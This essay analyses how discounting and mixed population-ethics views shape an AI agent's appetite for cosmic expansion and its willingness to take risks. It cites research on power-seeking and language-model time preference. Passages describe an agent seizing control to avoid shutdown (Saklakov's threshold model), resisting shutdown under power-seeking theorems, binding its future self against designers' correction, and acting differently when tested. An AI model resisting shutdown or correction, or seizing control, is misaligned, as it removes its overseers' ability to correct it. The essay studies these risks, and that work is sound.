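Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods, but he doubts that they can avoid it entirely if our actions might affect infinitely many people. Without discounting, a world that produces 1 unit of welfare a year forever and one that produces 2 both have infinite totals. With a 1% annual discount rate, the totals are 100 and 200, so the second world is better. But if infinitely many people are alive at the same time, discounting by date still leaves the total infinite.

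These arguments show at most that discounting can make a sum manageable, not that a benefit matters less because it is later. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen reports from informal polling that many people who want more public spending on education and the environment like the idea of a very low discount rate. They may not have considered that the same rate would also favour settling distant galaxies.

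### How far a discounting agent would go

Suppose an agent sends probes in every direction at a steady speed. After t years it controls a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³. If each region of space produces the same welfare every year, welfare per year is also proportional to t³. With exponential discounting at rate d, the total value is proportional to the integral of t³e^(−dt) over all future time, which is 6/d⁴. Doubling the discount rate therefore divides the value of expansion by 16.

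The year that contributes most is t = 3/d, when t³e^(−dt) is highest. This is 300 years at a discount rate of 1% and 100 years at 3%. An agent expanding at close to the speed of light would control everything within about 300 light years after 300 years. That region contains roughly 450,000 stars, out of at least 100 billion in the Milky Way. About 99% of the discounted value comes within 10/d years, or 1,000 years at 1%.

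Matter is not spread evenly through space. According to *The Superintelligent Will*, the settled volume might grow smoothly, but the resources inside it would grow in spurts as probes reached nearby stars and later nearby galaxies, and more steadily while they spread through the disc of the Milky Way. Growth would stop once no more galaxies were within reach. In a flat disc, resources grow in proportion to t², and the weightiest moment is 2/d. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the disc's shape makes little difference, because the disc is thick enough for a sphere to grow for several hundred years. At 0.1%, it brings the weightiest moment forward from 3,000 years to about 2,000.

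Other galaxies hardly count at these rates. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light years away, so at a discount rate of 1% a year, welfare there has less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the weight of welfare today. In the gamble test, an agent with a total goal accepted a 99.999999995% chance of losing everything to turn one galaxy into 20 billion. If it discounts at 1% and has to travel to the other galaxies, it should risk the Milky Way for them only if the chance of losing it is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

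An agent that discounts the future may still have reason to keep expanding. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom considers an agent that discounts exponentially while its resources grow only as a power of time. He argues that later expansion can remain worthwhile because discounting shrinks the present value of the resources a later probe uses by the same factor as the value of those it will gather. Suppose a probe launched in year T uses resources worth c and takes L years to reach something worth g on arrival. Its net value today is e^(−dT)(ge^(−dL) − c), where d is the discount rate. The launch date T affects the size of this value but not its sign, so if one such probe is worth launching now, an identical one will be worth launching in 100 million years.

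Discounting limits how long a single trip can be and still be worthwhile. If stars are five light years apart and the discount rate is 1% a year, the travel time lowers the benefit by only 5%, and the agent can keep moving to the next star indefinitely. But even if a new galaxy were worth 10³⁰ times the cost of the probe, the longest worthwhile trip would be about 6,900 years. The agent could settle the whole Milky Way one star at a time and never send a probe to Andromeda, unless stray stars along the way allowed it to make the journey in shorter trips. Sending the same probe directly to Andromeda would be worthwhile only if the discount rate were below about 0.003% a year.

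### Why discounting hardly slows early growth

Resources that grow at a rate g become e^(gt) times as large after t years. Discounting at a rate d multiplies their value by e^(−dt), so their discounted value changes by a factor of e^((g−d)t). As long as g is greater than d, an agent whose value is proportional to resources does better by investing everything and spending nothing. A volume proportional to t³ grows at a rate of 3/t, which falls to d after 3/d years, so its discounted value peaks then.

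Growth can move most of the value into the future even when an agent discounts future welfare. If a population grows by 2% a year for 1,000 years and the agent discounts at 1% a year, about 63% of the discounted welfare comes in the final century.

Self-copying machines could grow much faster than that. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ kilowatts, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²³ kilowatts. If the agent's machines doubled their power supply every year, they could go from humanity's current power use to the Sun's full output in about 44 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a unit of welfare at the end of that period would count for 27% as much as one today, but the power supply would be 19 trillion times larger. The Sun's output would be worth waiting for even at a discount rate of 50% a year.

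An agent that serves a fixed list of people would also invest. Under the general version of Ramsey's formula, it spends a fraction g − (g − d)/γ of its resources each year, where γ is the curvature of welfare. Its resources then grow at (g − d)/γ. With annual doubling and a discount rate of 1%, the agent would spend 1% a year on the logarithmic curve and 35% on the capped curve. The curvature affects how fast its resources grow, but they grow in both cases, as they do whenever g exceeds d.

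### The delay test

Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than 10 million years assumes no discounting. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million. If the only loss from waiting is the galaxies that become unreachable, an agent that could raise its chance of success from 80% to 81% should be willing to wait about 62 million years.

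With discounting at rate d, a delay of t years also multiplies the value of success by e^(−dt). Waiting is worthwhile if 0.81e^(−dt) exceeds 0.80, so the longest acceptable wait is ln(0.81/0.80)/d, or about 15 months at 1% a year.

The last column of the table uses the earlier example of an agent that runs a 20% risk of killing everyone if it acts now. The risk falls by 10% a year while the agent waits. The best time to act is when the risk has dropped to d/(d + s), where d is the discount rate and s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls.

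| Discount rate a year | Weightiest moment of expansion | Longest wait for one point less risk | Best wait if the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | when expansion ends | 62 million years | 175 years |
| 0.1% | 2,000 to 3,000 years | 12 years | 29 years |
| 1% | 300 years | 15 months | 8 years |
| 3% | 100 years | 5 months | none |
| 10% | 30 years | 6 weeks | none |

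A discount rate of 1% makes an agent with a total goal about as hasty as one that cares only about people alive today. If 0.76% of today's people die each year, each year of delay shrinks the benefit of success to them by about 0.76%, as a discount rate of 0.76% would. But medicine can lower the death rate, whereas nothing the agent does will lower its pure time preference.

The last column applies only if almost all the value comes after success. In the person-affecting timing model, by contrast, discounting could lengthen the wait, because people already have years of good life to lose.

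Moorhouse and MacAskill list the wrong discount rate among the mistakes that could lose most of the future's value, since people might quickly use up the resources they can reach instead of using them slowly and efficiently. In their example, one option makes next year better by some amount but makes every year for a million years from 2250 worse by half that amount. They say someone who discounts at 2% a year from 2100 would choose it. By direct calculation, that person would narrowly refuse, because the discounted losses are about 1.2 times the gain, but would accept if the losses began in 2265. Without discounting, the losses are about 500,000 times the gain.

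A given amount of energy may support more computation as the universe cools, so a patient civilisation might store its energy and wait. Some researchers dispute the details. If the idea is right, a discounting agent that ran its digital minds immediately would create far fewer lives than it could have by waiting.

### When the discount rate falls over time

Exponential discounting reduces the weight on welfare by the same proportion for each year of delay. People are often less consistent, and will give up a lot to avoid waiting until tomorrow but little to avoid waiting from the 100th day to the 101st. Hyperbolic discounting models this by giving welfare t years away a weight of (1 + kt)^(−a). The constant k sets how quickly the weight starts to fall, and a sets how steeply it falls in the long run.

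This small change in form has a large effect on reach. For large t, the weight is roughly proportional to t^(−a), so welfare from a growing sphere contributes about t^(3−a) in year t. If a is less than 3, later years contribute more and more. If a is between 3 and 4, each year eventually contributes less than the one before, but the total still grows without limit. The total is finite only if a is greater than 4. In the standard form, a equals 1, so an agent would care mostly about the most distant future that expansion allows. If k is 1%, welfare in Andromeda has a weight of about 1 in 25,000, which is small but still matters to an agent that could fill a whole galaxy.

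Even when a is greater than 4, the distant future matters much more than under exponential discounting. If k is 1% and a is 5, it takes about 40,000 years to get 99% of the total value, compared with 1,000 years at an exponential rate of 1%.

Hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent disagree with its later self. Suppose k is 10%, a is 1, and the agent is planning a launch in 100 years. An extra year of tests would raise the chance of success from 80% to 81%. Viewed from today, that year lowers the weight of success by only 0.9%, so the agent plans to run the tests. But when the launch date arrives, a year's delay lowers the weight by 9%, so the agent launches without them. If weights depend only on how long one has to wait, exponential discounting is the only form that avoids such reversals.

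An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to constrain its later self, perhaps by building a system that nobody could alter. That would be a problem for designers who may want to correct the agent. They could instead measure t from a fixed date, so that the weights never change. The agent would then keep to its plans but become more patient over time. In this example, its discount rate would fall from 10% a year at the start to 0.9% after a century, and distant galaxies would become more attractive to it.

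### What the power-seeking theorems show

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined how discounting affects an agent's reasons to gain power or avoid being switched off. They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. They express patience as a discount factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1% per step.

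One theorem by Turner and colleagues holds at every discount rate. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and everything it could do after going left has an exact counterpart among the things it could do after going right. Then going right is best for at least as many reward functions as going left. But they acknowledge that this condition is hard to meet. Their broader result about avoiding shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, without discounting. They only conjecture that agents that discount the future very little tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

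Thorstad, who criticises the theorems, seems to concede too much in describing shutdown as the least favoured option at every discount rate in one of their examples. In that example, an agent that shuts down stays in one state from its first move, while one that enters a room has to pass through a doorway first. The two futures have exact counterparts only if rewards collected along the way don't matter, which is true only without discounting.

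At the other extreme, an agent with a discount factor of zero cares only about its next reward. If the rewards in all states are drawn independently from the same distribution, it is equally likely to prefer left or right, however many options each leads to. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that short-sighted agents may gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. It also proves that for an agent that does not discount, staying put, where possible, is one of the most power-preserving actions, because the agent can always move later and loses nothing by waiting. For a similar reason, an undiscounted total goal has a large reach but creates little need to hurry.

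These theorems rest on counting reward functions, and Thorstad objects that we can learn little from such counts about an agent with a particular goal. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, at any discount rate. Yet a sensible agent would presumably see little difference between staying there forever and being switched off.

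This objection doesn't apply to a model of one agent with a known reward. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers an agent that earns a constant reward and faces a probability p of shutdown at each step. It can give up one step's reward to seize control, after which it is safe from shutdown forever. If it loses nothing else by seizing control, it gains from doing so when its discount factor is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p). With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the threshold is about 0.91.

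The formula simplifies to 1/(1 + √p), so the agent resists if its discount rate per step is below √p. If each step is a year, an agent that discounts at 1% would resist if the yearly chance of shutdown were above 1 in 10,000. The length of a step matters a great deal because it determines how much reward the agent gives up to seize control. If the chance of shutdown is 1% a year, the discount rate needed to deter the agent is 10% a year when it gives up a year's reward, but about 190% a year when it gives up only a day's.

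Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the agent loses everything if humans switch it off. A welfare agent would lose only the improvement it could have made to people's lives, which gives it less reason to resist. It would also count any harm the takeover did to people.

### Would a high discount rate make a goal safer?

A discount rate of 1% or 3% removes nearly all of an agent's reason to risk anything for other galaxies. But a takeover on Earth would be a greater danger to people alive today, and discounting at these rates does little to prevent one. The agent could still want the Sun's entire output within a few decades, and discounting would make it less willing to spend time making its plans safe.

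A discount rate restrains early growth only if it exceeds the growth rate, which is 69% a year, compounded continuously, if resources double annually. At that rate, a benefit ten years away counts for 0.1% as much as the same benefit today, so the agent would have little interest in slow medical research or in preventing gradual environmental damage. *The Superintelligent Will* mentions a very high discount rate as one reason a superintelligent agent might not develop some technologies. Saklakov notes that short-sighted agents may be easier to manage but ineffective at long tasks. Such an agent would also rush whatever still interested it, waiting no more than a week to raise its chance of success from 80% to 81%.

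Discounting also makes an agent more willing to accept distant disasters in exchange for earlier benefits. Suppose the population and its welfare would otherwise stay constant forever. At 3% a year, an agent would accept human extinction in 300 years in exchange for raising everyone's welfare by slightly more than 0.012% until then. A designer who chose that rate to keep a machine from seeking power would therefore also put humanity's long-term survival at risk, because the machine would give it so little weight.

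In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training rewards could also fail to determine an agent's discount rate. If all the training tasks lasted a few hours, an agent that discounted at 3% a year would behave almost identically to one that did not discount, and designers could not tell which they had built.

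Other agents may also be more patient. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people who discount less tend to save more and so come to own a growing share of the world's wealth, though major decisions might become permanent first. If two agents have logarithmic welfare, start with the same resources and earn the same return, the one that discounts at 0.1% a year would be about 8,000 times as rich after 1,000 years as the one that discounts at 1%. The impatient agent might even sell its claims to distant galaxies for more resources now, in which case its own reach would be small but someone else would settle the galaxies.

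A penalty for each galaxy taken is a better way to limit an agent's reach than a discount rate. It makes distant resources less attractive without giving the agent a reason to hurry or to neglect people who will live later.

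## What happens when a goal combines several of these views?

Few people are certain of one view about population, so a designer might give an AI a mixture of goals. Suppose the value of controlling R units of resource is a ln R + bR, where the first term comes from a goal with a fixed list of beneficiaries and the second from a total goal. One more unit then adds about a/R + b. Since a/R shrinks as R grows and b stays the same, the total goal contributes more of this gain than the other goal once R exceeds a/b. At 100 times that amount, it contributes about 99%. Giving the total goal a smaller weight raises the threshold but does not remove it.

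### A small weight on new lives

Suppose the model's agent gives full weight to the welfare of the 8.2 billion people alive now and a weight of p to the welfare of anyone it creates. It would do this if it had a credence (degree of belief) of p in the total view and the rest in presentism, and if a unit of welfare for an existing person counted equally on both. Spending one more unit of resources on new lives adds p/e to weighted welfare, and giving it to an existing person who has r units adds 1/r. The agent should therefore give resources to existing people until each has e/p units, and spend the rest on new lives.

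If p is 1%, each existing person gets 272 units. At 1 kilowatt per unit, about 1.3% of the sunlight that strikes the Earth would supply them all. The table shows what existing people get if the agent controls every accessible galaxy, and the risk of losing the Milky Way that it would accept for a chance to gain all the others.

| Weight on new lives | Units for each person alive now | Their welfare, as a share of the most they could have | Highest acceptable chance of losing everything |
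|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 × 10³⁴ | 100% | 29% |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 2.7 × 10³⁰ | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.7 trillion | 36% | 99.999999995% |
| 1% | 272 | 7% | 99.999999995% |

Even if the total view gets a weight of only one in a trillion, the agent gambles like one with a pure total goal. How much existing people lose depends on the welfare curve. On the capped curve 1 − 1/r, a 1% weight on the total view would leave each of them with only 20 units of resources, but that is enough for 95% of the welfare they could have.

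Many people's preferences may have a similar form. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the idea that people get rapidly diminishing returns from spending on themselves and roughly constant returns from spending on moral causes, so anyone rich enough would spend nearly everything extra on the causes. There is little sign of this so far. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. The linear part of someone's preferences need not be moral, and could instead be a wish for ever more temples to a favourite god.

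### Why large numbers favour the total view

The same thing happens when an agent divides its credence among more views. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider an agent with some credence in each of the total, average, variable-value, presentist and necessitarian views. The agent maximises expected moral value, which is the sum of an option's value on each view, weighted by the agent's credence in that view. As the number of possible future people grows, the total view's case for creating them grows without limit, while the other views' case against creating them stays bounded. A large enough population will therefore make the total view decisive, however low the agent's credence in it.

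Greaves and Ord test this with an example about settling space. People alive now could give up 10% of their quality of life for a century to start settlements on 100,000 planets. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The plan's gain on the total view is 100 million times its loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour the plan. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, the ratio would be about 50 and the required credence would be 2%.

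The margin is smaller in their example about extinction. Everyone alive gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity avoids imminent extinction, it can expect to last a million years with 7 billion people per century. The ratio is 99, so the total view prevails if the agent's credence in it is above about 1%.

Credence in several critical levels has the same effect as credence in their weighted average. An agent with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 2 acts as if it had 50% credence in a critical level of 0.4. Greaves and Ord warn that a lot of credence in high critical levels could reverse their conclusions if the new lives were mediocre. An agent that could choose how well new people live could avoid this by creating fewer, richer people. It would still want every galaxy, provided that some attainable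 life exceeded the weighted average critical level.

Including the average view does little to limit a combined goal's appetite for resources. With a large background population, the average view behaves like a critical-level view, and without one, little is ever at stake under it. An agent that divides its credence between the total and average views is more likely to follow the average view when the population is small, and always follows the total view when the population is large enough. Hurka's variable-value views show the reverse pattern, resembling the average view only when many people exist.

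The mixture also implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, with lives barely above the averaged critical level, even if the agent has almost no credence in the total view. Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward in exchange for your wallet, and the reward is so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. They think this gives us reason to amend expected value theory for minute probabilities, but not to ignore a view that deserves a credence of at least 1%, which is higher than some risks people sensibly insure their homes against.

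This is a good defence of taking a 1% credence seriously. But in the model, a weight of 1 in 10³⁰ is enough to make an agent gamble recklessly, and nobody can tell such a weight from zero. A designer could tell the agent to ignore any view below some minimum credence, but then a tiny change in credence near that minimum could completely change what the agent does.

### Can we compare value across views?

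Some philosophers, including Broome, deny that value on one view can be compared with value on another. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with a choice between 4 people at welfare 50 and 16 people at 25. The larger group's total is 200 higher and its average is 25 lower, so an agent with equal credence in the total and average views seems to have reason to prefer the larger group. But we could multiply every score on the average view by a million without changing how that view ranks anything, and the agent would then prefer the smaller group.

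The total view and presentism have a natural common scale, the one used above, because both give the same weight to a given benefit to someone who already exists. The total and average views also rank outcomes the same way when the population is fixed, but the scale that makes their scores match depends on the population's size. The objection is therefore a serious one against claims about what an uncertain person ought to do. It matters less to a designer, because any formula that adds two goals together already contains an exchange rate between them.

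### Giving each view an equal say

Another reply is to adjust each view's scale so that no view dominates merely because it uses bigger numbers. The simplest method gives each view's worst available outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1.

Suppose an agent applies this method to the accessible galaxies, with half its weight on the people alive now and half on a total goal. If existing people's welfare is logarithmic in resources, the best plan gives them 1.2% of the galaxies, or about 250 million. They get 95% of their maximum welfare, and the total goal gets 99% of its maximum. In the gamble test, the agent would risk the Milky Way for all the galaxies if the chance of losing were at most 64%. If the total goal had less than about 1.2% of the weight, it would get no galaxies.

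This method needs a best and a worst outcome, which some views lack. It also makes the value of a galaxy depend on how many others are available. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to give every view's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread across the options. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call a method of this kind variance voting.

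The result then depends on how one lists the options. With equal weights, existing people get 29% of the galaxies if the agent treats every number of galaxies they could get as equally likely. They get 2% if it treats every order of magnitude between one galaxy and 20 billion as equally likely. Greaves and Ord accept that the total view may not prevail in practice on approaches like these.

### A parliament of views

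Bostrom and Ord have suggested that a person unsure which view is right could imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain, so they can concede on matters of little importance to their view in return for influence elsewhere.

The Nash solution, a standard way to predict a bargain, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose one delegate represents people alive now and another represents a total goal. Without a deal, a coin toss will give one side every galaxy, so each side expects half of its maximum. Under the Nash solution, existing people get about 1.4% of the galaxies, which gives them 95% of their maximum and the total goal 99%.

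If each side would instead keep half the galaxies without a deal, no other division is better for both, so they would need something else to trade. For example, existing people could give up 98% of their galaxies and lose only 5% of their welfare, so they should agree if the other side could in return raise their chance of surviving from 90% to 95%. A parliament therefore needs a rule for what happens when talks fail, and that rule may matter as much as the number of delegates.

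### Leaving the Milky Way to the living

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a simpler deal between separate groups of people. A group with common-sense values turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and total utilitarians settle all the other accessible galaxies. The total utilitarians lose about one part in 20 billion of their goal's potential value. If the first group wants only to benefit the people alive now, and those people's welfare is logarithmic in resources, each person gets 56.8 points, 71% of the 80.5 in the earlier gamble. On the capped curve, they lose almost nothing.

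The forum essay *Stratified Utopia* describes the general pattern, in which nearby resources go to ordinary values and distant ones go to more exotic values. Mortality makes this division even easier to agree on, because people who live for 1,400 years cannot reach another galaxy and so lose nothing by giving other galaxies away.

Dividing space does not settle when to take a risk that could kill everyone. In the earlier example of a 20% risk, the best wait was eight months for existing people in Bostrom's model and 175 years for a total goal. The two sides cannot follow separate timetables, because both of their futures start on the same planet. The total side could still make a longer wait acceptable to the other side by paying for research on ageing or for cryonics.

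Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful about deals between two views that are both linear in resources and do not discount the future. If each view has its own very particular best use for a galaxy, then every galaxy used for one does little for the other. Views that disagree only slightly about the same lives may avoid this problem. In the model, each new person would get 2.7 units under a total goal and 1.65 under a prioritarian goal that takes the square root of welfare. If every new person gets 2.1 units instead, both goals achieve about 96% of their maximum. But there might be no such compromise between a total goal that counts digital minds and one that counts only biological people.

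### Threats and concentrated power

Trade today often fails because people distrust each other or cannot find a good deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to ease both problems by making contracts unbreakable and searching for deals that benefit everyone. But they see two other dangers.

The first is extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed. If people carry out even a few such threats, the damage could be large on views that give suffering more weight than happiness. In draft work that allows for moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. If a unit of resources can produce as much suffering as happiness, using a fifth of all resources to carry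 out threats would cancel out the rest of the future's value at a weight of 4, and one-eleventh would be enough at a weight of 10.

The second danger is that a few people will hold all the power. Views that none of them share would then have no resources to bargain with. Majority rule can also block deals, if the majority bans something it cares little about but a minority values highly. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, another essay from Forethought, adds that spreading power too thinly would be a problem. When everyone benefits from the same moral project, each would prefer the others to pay for it, so the project may need a government that can tax.

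Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, in discussing the Nash bargaining solution, that early bargains may be easier than late ones. People whose preferences combine a logarithmic part with a small linear part would give up distant galaxies today for little in return, because they still have much to gain from ordinary goods. Once they are rich enough for the linear part to dominate, they want the galaxies too.

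An agent with a mixed goal faces these dangers only if it deals with other agents. Bargaining between views within a single agent is just a way of reaching a decision, and the designer can leave threats out of the rules.

### What language models say about future people

Designers may also end up with a mixture they did not choose, because a language model learns from the writing of people who disagree. Individual people can hold mixed views too. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who preferred populations with higher total welfare and also those with higher average welfare. They thought it good to create happy people, but would call a population good overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones.

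The language models in the studies described here did not have to choose between a higher total and a higher average, so the evidence is only indirect. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measured how models respond to utilitarian moral dilemmas. Compared with ordinary people, the models strongly endorsed helping everyone impartially and strongly rejected harming some people to help others. The researchers discarded 5 of 30 sets of results as too inconsistent. Rejecting harm is reassuring in an agent that might otherwise replace humans with more efficient minds, but impartiality is compatible with all the additive and average views.

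*The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) reports a quick test of ten configurations of seven models in May 2026. The models tended to recommend the causes favoured by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, when asked where to give money. They usually avoided a clear answer about the most moral jobs until the prompt told them to pick one. Many people with very different views about population support the same charities, so these recommendations don't show which view the models' answers reflect.

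A forum experiment, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, asked models to choose among three responses to imagined scenarios. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 strongly favoured the responses focused on suffering. Like the asymmetry, this priority could lead an agent to reach many galaxies without filling them. The experimenter also gave the models principles that expressed more or less confidence in a "cosmic host", Bostrom's term for powerful beings elsewhere whose norms an AI might have reason to respect. One set of principles moved Gemini 3 Pro's choices by 15 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to shift.

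Training can change such answers too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that AI assistants pick up traits from human characters they resemble in stories. One of its measures classifies answers as favouring either future-focused or present-focused ethics. The future-focused label covers many claims, including that future people matter as much as present people and that reducing existential risk should be a top priority. A model could receive this label without holding a total view, since people with several other views accept both claims.

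### What they say about waiting

Researchers have studied time preference more directly, usually by offering models a choice between money now and more money later. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. When a model's choices were consistent enough, the researchers calculated the annual interest rate that best explained them. This rate doesn't necessarily reflect impatience about welfare, because a model might choose $100 now over $102 in a year on the grounds that the user could earn more at a bank.

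*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve closely fits GPT-4o's choices about delayed money. If the same curve applied to welfare over cosmic distances, other galaxies could matter a great deal to the model, but we can infer almost nothing from its choices about ordinary delays about how it would weigh millions of years. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delays and the amounts, from about $25 to $85, and found that most models' choices did not fit any normal pattern of discounting. Those models may not have a single discount rate.

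Even a consistent answer may describe someone else's preferences rather than the model's own. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model had to choose between up to 20 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. Asked to explain its answer, it wrote that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated when a typical human would switch. That explanation could also be made up, since models do not always describe their own processing accurately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offers a better check by tracing time preference through a model's internal activity as well as its choices. According to the same paper, a fitted discount curve also needs testing for stability across contexts.

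### From answers to goals

Wording can change a model's apparent values. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how much the form of a question shifts moral verdicts. On one measure, where zero means no bias, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.42 without reasoning and 0.23 with extensive reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored close to zero when it reasoned. *Utility Engineering* also estimated how many lives in one group a model would trade for lives in another. The forum discussion *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates* quotes a *Utility Engineering* researcher as saying that these rates move much closer to one-for-one if models can reason first.

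Consistent answers across many wordings would be good evidence of how a model will advise people, but weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent with its own resources, because it gives up nothing when it recommends a donation. Tests that let it spend a budget over a long task would be better evidence of the latter, although a model might behave differently if it recognised the test.

No test on ordinary choices could rule out that an agent gives a very small weight to new lives. Suppose the weight is one in a trillion. Creating a billion people at welfare 1 would count for only a thousandth of a point, no more than raising one existing person's resources by 0.1%. In almost any choice on Earth, the agent would act as if it cared only about people alive today. Yet once it controlled about 6% of the Sun's output, it would devote all additional resources to creating new people.
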